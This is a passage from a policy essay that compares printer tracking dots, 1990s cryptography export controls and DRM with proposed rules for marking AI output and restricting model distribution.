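For more than a decade, EFF's guide remained the main public account of how to read the dots, but it covered only one product line. Timo Richter, Stephan Escher, Dagmar Schönfeld and Thorsten Strufe, of the Technical University of Dresden, extended it in *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (2018). They explain that every printer leaves accidental traces, such as banding or worn edges, but that these usually identify only the model. A deliberate code can identify the individual device.

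TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) reports that a research team collected 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers. Some of the prints came from a German research centre that had studied the dots in 2005. The team wrote software to find the dots on a scanned page, work out which pattern they follow and decode it.

The software found four coding schemes, one previously unknown. Moody reports in *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots* that their grids have 48, 64, 69 and 98 positions. The researchers could extract the manufacturer and serial number from all four schemes, and for some printers also the date and time. The study also showed that a user can mask the code.

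Printers by Brother, Samsung and Tektronix seemed to print no tracking code, according to The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018). EFF's older survey also found no dots from Samsung printers, but it records yellow dots from two Brother models. The two groups may have tested different machines. A page without visible dots may still carry some other mark. Documents EFF obtained from the government describe a later generation of tracking that slightly shifts dots the printer has to print anyway, without adding any.

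The decoder also became outdated. Anzuoni, who runs a small press in New York, tried it on a commercial print from a Xerox PrimeLink C9065 and on a page from a smaller DocuColor printer. It found nothing on either, even though he could see the dots on the DocuColor page under ultraviolet light. He suspects the manufacturers changed their codes after the study, or his machines used a pattern the Dresden team never saw. Either way, the companies can still read their own dots, but outsiders have to work out each new format from scratch.

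### Did the dots catch counterfeiters?

The procedure for using the dots is well documented. When someone brings a suspect note to the Secret Service, the agency reads the printer's brand and serial number from the dots and contacts the company. Pagano called the industry extraordinarily helpful. The Dutch railway police used the same procedure to trace forged tickets to the buyers of the printers. In its 1998 report, the central bankers' group called its tracing system a success.

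The results are much harder to judge. Officials have confirmed that they use the dots to trace counterfeits, but the public record has no count of the counterfeit notes that carried readable dots, the machines investigators found or the convictions that followed. There is also no comparison of counterfeiting before and after the dots were introduced, or between countries that did and did not press for them.

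The rise in counterfeiting on copiers and printers doesn't show that tracking dots were ineffective. A Secret Service spokesman said in October 2005 that these machines produced 56 per cent of counterfeit currency, up from 1 per cent ten years earlier (Bray, *Privacy worries?*). Colour copiers had been printing dots throughout that period. But the figure is a share, so it could have risen because traditional forgers with printing presses became less active. It also doesn't separate laser printers from inkjets, which became cheap and common in homes during those years. EFF knows of no inkjet that deliberately prints its serial number. Some counterfeiters may have chosen inkjets to avoid the dots, though hardly anyone outside the industry knew about the code before 2004. That secrecy made the dots a poor deterrent, so they were more useful for finding counterfeiters afterwards.

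So the dots probably helped investigators in individual cases, and nobody has shown that they reduced counterfeiting.

### The arrest of Reality Winner

The dots became famous through a case about a leak, not counterfeiting. In May 2017 the news site The Intercept received a classified National Security Agency (NSA) report on Russian hacking before the 2016 American election. On 30 May it contacted the agency to verify the document and shared scanned images of it. It published the story on 5 June, and a few hours later the Justice Department announced the arrest of Reality Winner, an NSA contractor.

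The published scans still contained the yellow dots. Robert Graham of Errata Security (2017) enlarged a blank part of the page, entered the pattern into EFF's online program and obtained a date and a serial number. Fortune (2017) reported that the document was printed on 9 May 2017 by a printer with model number 54 and serial number 29535218. Graham pointed out that the NSA logs every print job, so it could match the time and the machine to a person.

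The affidavit behind Winner's arrest, in the passage that Lifehacker quotes, describes how the agency traced her through an internal audit. The audit found that six people had printed the report, and an examination of their desk computers showed that one of them, Winner, had been in email contact with the news outlet. EFF, which had good reason to publicise an abuse of the dots, noted that the affidavit never mentions them and that they may have played no role. But many reports concluded that the dots had given her away, and TU Dresden repeated in its press release that investigators had reportedly identified her through them.

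The agency had the scans before the arrest, so it could have read the dots and left them out of the affidavit. Even then, the dots would have added little. Investigators would have needed the print log to connect a serial number and time to a name, and the log had already reduced the suspects to six. The dots could have distinguished among those six or confirmed the result, but the emails did the same. An employer with complete print logs hardly needs the dots. They matter more when a page comes from a machine that nobody monitors, as most forged banknotes do.

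The case does show that the mark stayed readable through printing, folding, posting, scanning and publication as a PDF, even though nobody had tried to preserve it. It also shows that a blogger using a web page could read the mark in 2017, whereas in 2004 that had required the manufacturer's help.

### Machines that refuse the job

Copier makers built in a second defence against counterfeiting, which stops the copy instead of tracing it. Central banks print a faint pattern into their notes, and Errata Security shows the one on a $20 bill. The copier's software searches the scanned image for that pattern and blocks the copy if it finds it. Software companies adopted the idea too. Adobe's image editor, Photoshop, has blocked users from opening pictures of many banknotes since 2003, using a detection module from the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group.

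A copier that refuses to copy banknotes has to recognise them, but it need not keep any information about the user, and the owner notices when it refuses. A copier that adds tracking dots needs no such recognition, and prints identifying marks on forged notes, birthday cards and political leaflets alike. Banknotes are unusually well suited to refusal because the institutions that want to prevent copying also design the notes, and can add whatever signal a copier needs. Very few people have a good reason to make a realistic copy of a banknote, so a mistaken refusal does little harm.

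Two American states now want 3D printers to block the making of gun parts. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) reports that New York passed the first such law in 2026. The law could require printers for homes and businesses to include technology that blocks the making of firearms. About a third of the states already restrict home-made guns without serial numbers, but unlike New York's law, those restrictions apply to the people who make or own the guns rather than to the printers. Police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, though the federal figures don't show how many were 3D-printed.

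California followed in the autumn. According to *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026), the law exempts existing machines, and its main requirement can't take effect until ASTM, a technical standards organisation, has acted. The blocking software could also misidentify ordinary machine parts as gun components.

That risk arises because the printer has to identify gun parts by shape. Central banks put a pattern on their money, but people who share gun designs have no reason to label them. A tube, a spring housing or a bracket can belong to a gun or to a garden pump, and the designer can also alter the shape or split a part in two. The industry estimates that there are already more than three million 3D printers in the world, up from about 30,000 in 2012, so a rule that exempts existing machines will leave many unrestricted printers in use for years.

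Legislators who regulate AI output have the same choice: they can require systems to refuse some requests or to mark everything they produce. A rule to refuse deceptive pictures would face worse problems than a similar rule for 3D printers, because whether a picture deceives depends on how someone later uses it. A rule to mark every picture avoids the need to judge this, as the dots did, but it also affects people who have done nothing wrong.

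### Privacy objections and the case for the dots

Critics objected above all to the lack of legal limits. EFF wrote in 2005 that no law confined the dots to counterfeiting investigations or required a court order before an agency traced a page. The Secret Service said it used the code only in criminal cases. Xerox said it dealt with each request individually and identified only machines suspected of printing money, never those that had printed letters or pamphlets. John Morris, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation, replied that such a promise did not reassure him without a statute behind it. He also thought customers should at least receive a notice, which manufacturers did not provide and the law did not require.

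EFF's lawyers worried most about anonymous political speech. Lee Tien compared colour printers to the equipment used to make samizdat, the banned literature that Soviet dissidents secretly copied and shared. Bray doubted that American police would bother to examine billions of ordinary pages, but he imagined an informer obtaining a religious tract that a Cuban worshipper had printed on an office printer. The manufacturers sell the same machines in free and repressive countries. Anzuoni discovered that he had unknowingly distributed traceable pages for years. The dots were on nearly everything his press had published, including *Salty Wet*, a visual essay on political resistance in Hong Kong.

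In 2008, the European Commission's commissioner for justice, freedom and security stated that such tracking "may give rise to the violation of fundamental human rights", namely privacy and private life, as quoted by Anzuoni. The commissioner was expressing a concern and did not find that any company had broken the law. The dots remained in use, and in 2017 EFF added a warning to its list of printers that all recent colour laser printers probably use some form of tracking code, visible or not.

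The dots have a reasonable defence too. Counterfeiting harms people who accept forged notes in good faith, and colour copiers let people with no printing skills forge them. The code restricts nobody's printing. It records nothing about the content of a page, and it stays on the paper, so nobody collects a central record of what people print. To misuse it, someone must first get hold of a page and then obtain the buyer's name from a company, which makes mass surveillance impractical.

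But they do little for a person whom a government already wants to find. A pamphleteer intends to hand out pages to strangers, and a determined government can force a distributor to open its records. The defence also applies equally to a code with clear legal limits and one without them. Counterfeiting could justify the dots, but it did not justify hiding them from customers for twenty years or letting an agency and a company decide how to use them.

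### The dots and the five questions

Few parties had to comply. Making a laser printer requires precise optics and a factory, and people can't download one, so agreements with fewer than twenty manufacturers could cover most of the market. Coverage still had gaps. In EFF's survey, 39 of 51 Hewlett-Packard models showed yellow dots, but none of Oki's 14 or Samsung's four did. AI companies that run their own models are a similar chokepoint, but people who download open weights are not.

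One successful attack did not defeat the system, mainly because the printer adds the dots at the last step, which the user does not control. Crean told Tuohey that a chip close to the laser adds them about 20 billionths of a second before the page prints, and that anyone who tampers with it will probably break the printer. The Dresden software made one team's work available to everyone, but each user still had to know about the dots, find the software and own a printer with a known pattern. Users of an open-weight image generator do control the last step, and one copy with the marking removed can give thousands of people unmarked pictures, including people who never meant to avoid marks.

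Manufacturers also had good reasons to keep the dots, which protected their access to foreign markets at almost no cost and could not drive away customers who did not know about them. AI providers, by contrast, have to mark their output openly, and some of their users have said they would leave. Xerox later confirmed the dots and presented them as a security feature, and buyers did not force it to abandon them, which suggests that disclosure need not ruin sales. But most buyers of colour printers had few alternatives, whereas a user who dislikes a marked image generator can download another.

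Tracking dots could help investigators trace forgeries with only partial coverage. A detective who finds dots on one forged note in five has leads he would otherwise lack, and nobody treats a note as genuine because it has no dots. Only investigators had to read the code, and they could ask the manufacturer to interpret it. The industry therefore never needed a common format or a public detector, and each company could change its pattern at will. Marks under the new AI laws are meant to inform ordinary viewers, which requires shared formats, public detectors and nearly complete coverage. Partial coverage and private codes are still enough for police who want to trace a fraudulent picture to the company that generated it.

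The harm fell on people who needed anonymity, and it grew as more people learned to read the dots. In 1990 a few companies and agencies could identify a printed page's origin, and by 2005 so could anyone with a DocuColor print, a magnifying glass and EFF's guide. A serial number meant only for investigators can become public after the pages are in circulation, when the publisher can't recall them. AI laws require public detectors from the start. If a provider puts a user's account number in its watermark, every picture the user has already shared could expose them in the same way, unless the number is meaningless without the provider's records.

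## The record of cryptography export controls

Printer makers could put tracking dots on every page because people could get colour laser printers only from them. Encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, is harder to control because a competent programmer can write it at home and anyone can copy it for free. The United States nevertheless spent half a century trying to slow the spread of strong encryption abroad. Its controls restricted who could receive the software but did not mark what the software produced, so their record is most relevant to rules about distributing AI models, such as California's duty on hosting platforms.

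### Encryption as a munition

For most of the Cold War, governments and armed forces bought nearly all encryption equipment, and American law put it on the same list as weapons. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) recounts how it stayed on that list long after banks and software companies also needed encryption. Whitfield Diffie helped invent the public-key cryptography that secures internet commerce, and both he and Landau opposed the controls.

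An exporter needed a licence from the State Department, and approval took weeks or months. The application had to name the product and the actual customer, but software companies often sold through resellers and did not know who their customers were. The seller's contract also had to bind the foreign buyer to the approved uses, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress. The department had no deadline, could refuse on grounds as general as the national interest, and did not have to defend its decision in court.

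The controls covered some programs that contained no encryption. If a program had a slot where users could insert their own encryption module, the State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) treated it as cryptography. This closed a gap like the one the EU's marking rule leaves open for bare model weights.

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the company RSA Data Security agreed on an easier way to get export approval for ordinary software. A product qualified if it used one of two RSA algorithms with a key of no more than 40 bits and did not let users change the encryption. The vendor also had to encrypt test data from the State Department and send back the correct result. The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and concluded that it was probably a political compromise. Banks could export stronger products for financial transactions,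 and foreign subsidiaries of American companies usually got licences for their own use.

The National Research Council identified two aims for the export controls. One was to delay the worldwide use of strong encryption, which senior intelligence officials expected to spread eventually. The other was to learn about new products and influence their design, since every exporter had to show its product to the government. The controls can therefore fairly be judged by how long they delayed the spread of strong encryption and how much influence they gave the government over product design.

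### The arithmetic of a 40-bit key

A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. An eavesdropper who knows the algorithm can try them one after another until the message becomes readable. On average, this takes about 550 billion attempts, half the number of possible keys.

In the 1990s several public challenges measured how long this took. The speeds below come from Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*. Dividing the number of keys by the speed gives the time for a complete search.

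| Challenge | Computers | Keys per second | Time to try every 40-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers in France | 850,000 | 15 days |
| August 1995 | Machines of about 200 volunteers | 4.5 million | 68 hours |
| January 1997 | About 250 idle machines at Berkeley | 28 million | 11 hours |
| July 1998 | One purpose-built machine | 88.8 billion | 12 seconds |

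The first challenge was a fictitious customer's order to Netscape's online shop. Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA searched just over half the keys in eight days and recovered the name and address. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same in eight days on a single graphics computer that cost $83,000.

In *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, Goldberg (1997) announced that he had broken RSA's 40-bit challenge in under three and a half hours. Stewart (1997) replied that Goldberg had been slightly lucky, because he had tried only about 350 billion keys at 100 billion an hour. The average search at that speed would have taken five and a half hours, which was still far too short to protect a business plan or a medical file.

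The last row is an illustration, because the EFF's 1998 machine could search only keys for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an American government standard with a 56-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the work, so searching all 56-bit keys takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long as searching all 40-bit keys. At 88.8 billion keys a second, the machine would have taken a little over nine days to search every DES key, but it found the right one after 56 hours, about a quarter of the way through. At the same speed, searching every 128-bit key would take about 10²⁰ years.

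Limiting keys to 40 bits gave the NSA only part of what it wanted. Anyone with enough time could find the key to an individual message, but mass surveillance still depended on most people not encrypting at all. Diffie and Landau point out that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. If even a few per cent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit encryption, nobody could have found the keys fast enough to sort it.

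### Weaker software for Americans too

American law never restricted encryption inside the country. A company could sell strong software at home and weak software abroad, but two versions required extra marketing, manufacturing and support, and foreign customers would know they were getting an inferior product. About half of the industry's sales were abroad. Many vendors therefore made a single version, weak enough to export, for all their customers.

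Netscape made two versions of its browser. The boxed version, sold in the United States and Canada, supported 128-bit keys. The version on the internet had to use weak encryption because foreigners could download it, and most Americans used that version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could install a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected many would not.

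Defaults may help an AI mark as they helped export controls. Most people who use a marked image generator will never look for an unmarked one, just as most Netscape users never bought the boxed version with stronger encryption. But an eavesdropper could exploit the majority's weak encryption, whereas a mark on an honest user's picture does not help identify an unmarked fake.

### PGP and the printed program

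In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon spread across the internet and abroad. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, and in January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charging anyone or giving a reason.

Diffie and Landau suspect that MIT Press influenced the decision by publishing PGP's source code as a printed book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government did not challenge the publisher's implicit claim that the constitutional right to free speech protected a printed book, but it still claimed control over the same code in electronic form. A foreigner could therefore lawfully buy the book and scan it, but could not lawfully receive the code on a disk. Bernstein, Junger and Karn each challenged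 that distinction in court.

Printing would not work for AI weights. Ant Group's image model has 6 billion parameters, which would fill about eight million pages at two bytes per parameter, two hexadecimal characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page. However, publishers of weights do not need paper if a website somewhere will host the file.

Most people did not use PGP, even though it was available. A user had to hear of the program, install it, manage keys and persuade correspondents to do the same. The export rules could therefore fail to stop people who badly wanted privacy and still leave most email unencrypted.

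### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the government tried another approach, a chip called Clipper that encrypted telephone calls with 80-bit keys, far stronger than the 40-bit keys allowed for export. In return, two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. Each call carried the sending chip's identity and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police with legal authority could combine the two halves of the chip's key to decrypt the call's key and listen in.

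The field worked much like a compulsory mark, because the receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless a valid-looking field came with it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that this test was weak because it relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could find a meaningless field that passed the test by trying values at random, in well under an hour on average. The user could then use the government's strong encryption without giving the government access to the call.

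Blaze found that the chip accepted any mark that looked right, because it could not check whether the mark was true. He did not break the encryption. A longer checksum would have made his method impractical, so the flaw does not prove that every compulsory mark must fail. Buyers also had other reasons to avoid Clipper, since few people wanted a telephone to which the government held the keys. According to Diffie and Landau, few people adopted the standard and most observers considered it a failure.

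### How the controls ended

In late 1996 the government moved most cryptography from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, which regulates goods with both civilian and military uses. Many of the officials moved too, so exporters expected little to change. During 1997 and 1998, companies could export 56-bit products fairly freely if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. The government relaxed the rules on 56-bit encryption further in September 1998, two months after the EFF's machine had broken a 56-bit key, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

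Congress was meanwhile considering a bill that would have lifted controls on most encryption exports and taken the decision away from the administration. In 1999 the bill passed all five committees that had to consider it. On 16 September, before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself.

After the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000, key length largely ceased to matter. Companies could export mass-market products of any strength after a single government review, meant to take no more than 30 days. Officials kept more control over sales to foreign governments and equipment for large communications networks. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes three remaining requirements: a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign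 governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

People who published source code on the internet only had to notify the government when they posted it. Diffie and Landau saw little purpose in this, since the intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway. Since 2021 the duty has covered only published code that uses non-standard cryptography.

The spread of the internet and pressure from business explain much of the retreat. The government also wanted to buy commercial software with good security, which companies would not develop if they could not export it. Diffie and Landau also point to open-source software, a cause that matters for open-weight models. The controls were based on the assumption that an identifiable manufacturer made each program and decided who received it, but by the late 1990s volunteers in many countries were writing software together and publishing all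 the code. Foreign programmers could add encryption to an American operating system exported without it.

### Counting foreign products

The best-known evidence against the controls is a 1999 survey by Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, which identified 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES. The team judged foreign and American products to be of similar quality on average.

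Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against encryption controls, paid for part of the work, and the researchers collected much of their information from websites, trade publications and a public call for entries. Even if the count was greatly exaggerated, hundreds of products would remain, so a foreign customer who wanted strong encryption in 1999 could find it.

Some foreign companies grew because of the controls. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory committee's description of Brokat, a German company that sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within about four years, Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. It then expanded into other e-commerce software, so American companies risked losing more than encryption sales.

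*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise and found 865 products from 55 countries. Of the 546 products from outside the United States, 44 per cent were free and 34 per cent were open source. The two foreign totals do not show a decline between 1999 and 2016, because neither team claimed to have found every product. Hardly any of the 1999 products were on the 2016 list. Some projects kept copies of their code in several countries, and at least one company, Silent Circle, had moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland.

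The 1999 count cannot show how many products there would have been without export restrictions, or how many people used the ones that existed. Schneier and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that it proved the restrictions "did nothing to reduce [the products'] availability around the world".

### The case that the controls worked

The National Research Council considered both questions in 1996 and concluded that supporters and critics were each partly right. Critics could already point to a list of 1,181 encryption products worldwide. But when the Commerce Department and the NSA looked for foreign general-purpose software with built-in encryption, such as a word processor or operating system, they found none. Nearly all the foreign products listed were separate security tools that a customer had to choose, buy and learn to use.

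Many of those tools were also poor. The Council's committee read the brochures and manuals of some foreign products and found that one British program accepted a single-character key. Another British manual recommended one master key for a whole organisation. The compilers of the list had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products on it. The committee added that American security tools were not necessarily better, but that American companies dominated the market for everyday software, and encryption had to be built into that software if ordinary people were to use it.

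The supporters therefore had good grounds to say that the controls slowed the use of encryption. The size of the effect is uncertain, because few Americans encrypted their messages either, although they were free to. The National Research Council thought that a lack of interest in security and the export rules were probably both responsible. The rules also contributed to low use in the United States, because they discouraged companies from building strong encryption into products for any market.

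Even Diffie and Landau conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. It failed when the internet gave millions of people a reason to want encryption and an easy way to get it. During its last decade, it still kept strong encryption out of the default settings of widely used software for several years, and intelligence agencies benefited from each year of delay.

The export controls were least effective against the most capable targets. Major foreign powers developed their own encryption, which was unbreakable in practice and which an American export ban could not affect. Controls on AI generators would probably have the same weakness. Casual users would accept the default behavior of their usual product, while a state propaganda agency could run and modify its own model.

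### Weak keys in 2015

Many websites still accepted "export" settings, which used short keys, in 2015, fifteen years after the liberalisation. Netscape's engineers and others had included these settings in the protocols they designed in the 1990s to protect web connections, so that strong and weak software could communicate. At the start of each connection, the browser and the website agreed on a setting that both supported. Operators thought it harmless to keep accepting the export settings, because modern browsers no longer requested them.

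On 3 March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) then tracked. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website could change the browser's opening request to ask for export-grade encryption. The website replied with a 512-bit RSA key, which works differently from the keys above and needs far more bits for the same strength. A programming error made many browsers accept this key although they had not asked for it. The attacker could then break the key and read or alter the traffic.

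*A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) put the price of breaking one export RSA key at about $100. On the day of the announcement, 36.7 per cent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still supported such keys. This fell to 6.5 per cent a week later and 1.8 per cent a year later. Most operators evidently did not need the old setting and had never bothered to turn it off.

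The second attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. It targeted the Diffie-Hellman exchange, another way of agreeing on a key, in which both sides calculate with a large prime number that the website chooses. The export version limited the prime to 512 bits. For *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues scanned 539,000 secure sites among the million most popular domains and found that 8.4 per cent, about 45,000, supported the export version.

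Most of the computation needed to break such an exchange depends only on the prime, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable sites used the same one. After a week of preparation for that prime, the team could break each connection in about a minute. The prime came with Apache, a widely used web server program, whose developers had added it in 2005, five years after the export limit ended.

These figures count vulnerable websites, not people who were attacked. Programmers' mistakes and neglect also contributed to both flaws, but neither attack would have been possible in this form without the export settings, which engineers included only because the law required weak versions. Adrian concludes that cryptography regulations have lasting effects and that nobody can assign encryption by nationality on a global network.

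### Export controls on AI models

In January 2025 the Commerce Department applied export controls to model weights for the first time. Its AI diffusion rule required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies. The rule excluded published weights. It also excluded closed models less capable than the best open one, since a buyer refused a licence could download the open model instead. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

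The rule avoided the PGP problem by excluding model weights that were already public. This also let developers decide whether a model was controlled, because they could remove its weights from the rule's scope by publishing them. A provenance mandate with the same exclusion would not cover models with published weights, whose marks are the easiest to remove.

The government's next attempt targeted a single company, the American AI developer Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it an "is-informed" letter, which tells one exporter that it needs a licence for a particular item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and access to them by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm called this step unprecedented.

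Anthropic disabled Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for all customers, including Americans. The order concerned only foreigners, but an online service cannot easily establish its users' nationalities. Netscape had faced a similar problem with its free browser. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order, so outsiders had to rely on the company's description of it.

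The Commerce Department later authorised release to certain trusted partners, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that the department had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added safeguards in the meantime.

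Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticized the reversals, calling the administration's approach volatile and arguing that it undercut global safety and governance. A defender could answer that the government obtained safeguards within three weeks, much as the old licensing process let officials influence the design of encryption products. Both can be right, because an unpublished order to one company can work quickly and still leave every other company with little idea of the rules.

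The directive does show how much control a government has over a model that runs on its developer's servers. One letter removed two of the most advanced models from the market. If Anthropic had published the weights, the letter could have stopped further downloads from the company but could not have removed the copies people already had.

### What each side takes from the 1990s

Opponents of later technology mandates have often cited this history. Schneier and colleagues used their survey to argue against proposals to make companies build government access into encryption. They argued that because laws about product features are national but software is available worldwide, careful criminals would switch to a foreign product. The law would then mostly affect innocent users and weaken their security. Adrian used FREAK and Logjam to argue against the same proposals.

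The first half of that argument applies almost unchanged to AI marks. Anyone who wants unmarked pictures can download a generator from a country that doesn't require marks. The second half applies much less, because a back door exposes every user to anyone who learns how to open it, while a mark that only identifies the generator does little harm to the person who made the picture and may help the people who see it. A law requiring marks can therefore be worth having even if only honest users comply, as long as nobody treats a missing mark as proof that a picture is real.

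Supporters of controls on AI models point out that encryption was unusually hard to contain. One programmer could write PGP, but a leading AI model requires thousands of specialised chips and a large company. This is a good reason to expect that a government can slow the development of new frontier models. The argument is weaker once a developer has published a model, and the image generators that matter most for deceptive pictures are already small and public.

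### Restricting copies compared with marking output

The export controls did not add a mark to encrypted messages, so they offer no evidence about how well a mark survives editing or how accurately a detector reads it. The five questions still help show where a restriction on distribution is likely to work.

American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales in the mid-1990s, so the licensing office could control the export of mainstream products, though not the spread of PGP. California will have some control over the large hosting platforms from January, but someone who cannot find a generator with its provenance marking removed there can look on a foreign website, as foreigners once did for encryption.

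Breaking 40-bit encryption took a new search for every key, whereas one copy of a strong program could supply any number of people evading the export controls. An AI model stripped of its provenance marking can be copied in the same way. Even so, the extra effort of finding PGP instead of using the default browser protected the policy for years. A hosting rule could preserve some of that extra effort for AI by making unmarked generators harder to find, though it cannot eliminate them.

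The controls helped intelligence agencies but cost software companies sales, and the companies lobbied until the policy changed. Marking costs AI providers less than being shut out of export markets would, but if marking drives customers away, providers will have the same reason to press for repeal.

Export controls could be very useful to the NSA even if they didn't keep encryption from everyone, because the agency could read any message left unencrypted. But the controls had the least effect on the people most determined to avoid them, and a provenance mandate must reach those people before viewers can trust unmarked pictures.

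Much of the harm fell on American users, who got weaker software for years, and on visitors to websites that still accepted export keys in 2015. The software that checks AI marks could create a similar lasting weakness. The EU's Code of Practice allows poorly protected signing keys on users' own machines, and if the checking software fully trusts those keys, forgers will use them, just as the FREAK attack used export keys.

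## The record of copy protection and digital rights management

Record labels, film studios and software companies wanted to sell a customer a song, a film or a program and still control what the customer did with it at home. This was harder than keeping strong encryption away from certain buyers, which was the aim of export controls. A typical digital rights management (DRM) system encrypts a file and supplies the key separately, with a licence that limits, for example, the number of machines on which the file will play.

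### A lock delivered with its key

Ordinary encryption protects a message that the sender and the recipient both want to keep from a third person. With DRM, the recipient is also the likely opponent. A player has to decrypt a film to show it, so the key must be somewhere in the customer's equipment, and the manufacturer can only hide it.

Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a chapter of a security textbook, describes the hard-to-copy disks and dongles (small devices that a program checked for before it would run) that software publishers used in the 1980s. Hobbyists removed the protection routines from programs for sport and raced to publish the results. Even paying customers often used the unprotected copies because they were easier to back up and generally more reliable. Most publishers of mass-market software eventually gave up on technical protection and relied on suing companies that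 used unlicensed copies.

Protection lasted longer where the seller kept control of some part of the system. Games consoles run only programs that carry an approved signature. Pay-TV companies put their keys on smartcards, which they could replace cheaply after attackers broke them. In 2008 Anderson suggested that software running on the vendor's own servers might be the ultimate copy protection, and much of the industry has since moved to that model. An AI company that marks output on its own servers has the same advantage.

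### Why one break can serve everyone

Four Microsoft employees set out the general problem in 2002. By "darknet", Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, mean any network through which people share copies, from floppy disks in a school playground to file-sharing programs. They make three assumptions:

1. Some users will obtain any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy.
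2. Users will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users.

Copy protection can fail even if only a tiny share of users can break it. Suppose that one buyer in a million has both the ability and the will to break a film's protection, and that three million people buy the film. The chance that at least one of them breaks it is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^3,000,000, or about 95 per cent. Once that person shares an unprotected copy, other people can use it without any skill.

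Engineers try to avoid "break once, break everywhere" designs, in which breaking one player shows an attacker how to break every other player of its kind. They can give each player different secrets, so that the attacker has to start again with the next one. This helps less than it seems to, because someone who breaks only one player can still publish the unprotected film.

How much a leak matters depends on how people find copies. Biddle and colleagues argue that even weak DRM is highly effective if people share only within small, isolated groups, but that even sophisticated DRM is useless if everyone can get a copy at once. Lawsuits had effectively closed Napster, the first big file-sharing service, because it kept a central index of files. The team expected further lawsuits to drive sharing back into groups of friends, but thought popular works would still spread quickly from one group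 to the next. Stripped generators could spread in the same way, even if California's hosting rule kept them off the large platforms.

Biddle and colleagues advised sellers to compete with the darknet on convenience and price. The music and film industries eventually did so through streaming, and Anderson thinks the copyright fight was essentially over by 2010. Streaming services still use DRM, but a subscriber who can play almost anything for a monthly fee has little reason to break it.

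### Copy-control bits in digital recorders

US law had already required one kind of mark and detector. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required every consumer digital audio recorder to include the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. The system used two flags in the digital signal. One indicated whether the rights holder restricted copying, and the other whether the recording was an original or a copy. A recorder could make any number of digital copies of a restricted original, but it flagged each one as a copy, and other recorders would then refuse to copy it digitally.

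The Act also required manufacturers to pay rights holders a royalty of 2 per cent on recorders and 3 per cent on blank media, and in return it protected consumers from lawsuits over non-commercial copying.

The law did not cover ordinary computers, because recording music was not their main purpose. By 1998, according to Anderson, MP3 music files made up about 40 per cent of network traffic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Act also did not cover the Rio, a portable MP3 player, because it took its files from a computer's hard disk. The copy-control rule still applied to a kind of machine that fewer and fewer people used. The EU's marking rule has a similar weakness where it covers complete AI systems but not model weights alone.

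### DVD encryption

For DVDs, the film and electronics industries used a contract instead of a statute. The Content Scramble System (CSS) encrypted the films, and a manufacturer that wanted the keys had to sign a licence restricting what its players could do. Each disc stored about 400 encrypted copies of its own key, one for each player key. If a player key leaked, the studios could in principle leave the matching copy off future discs.

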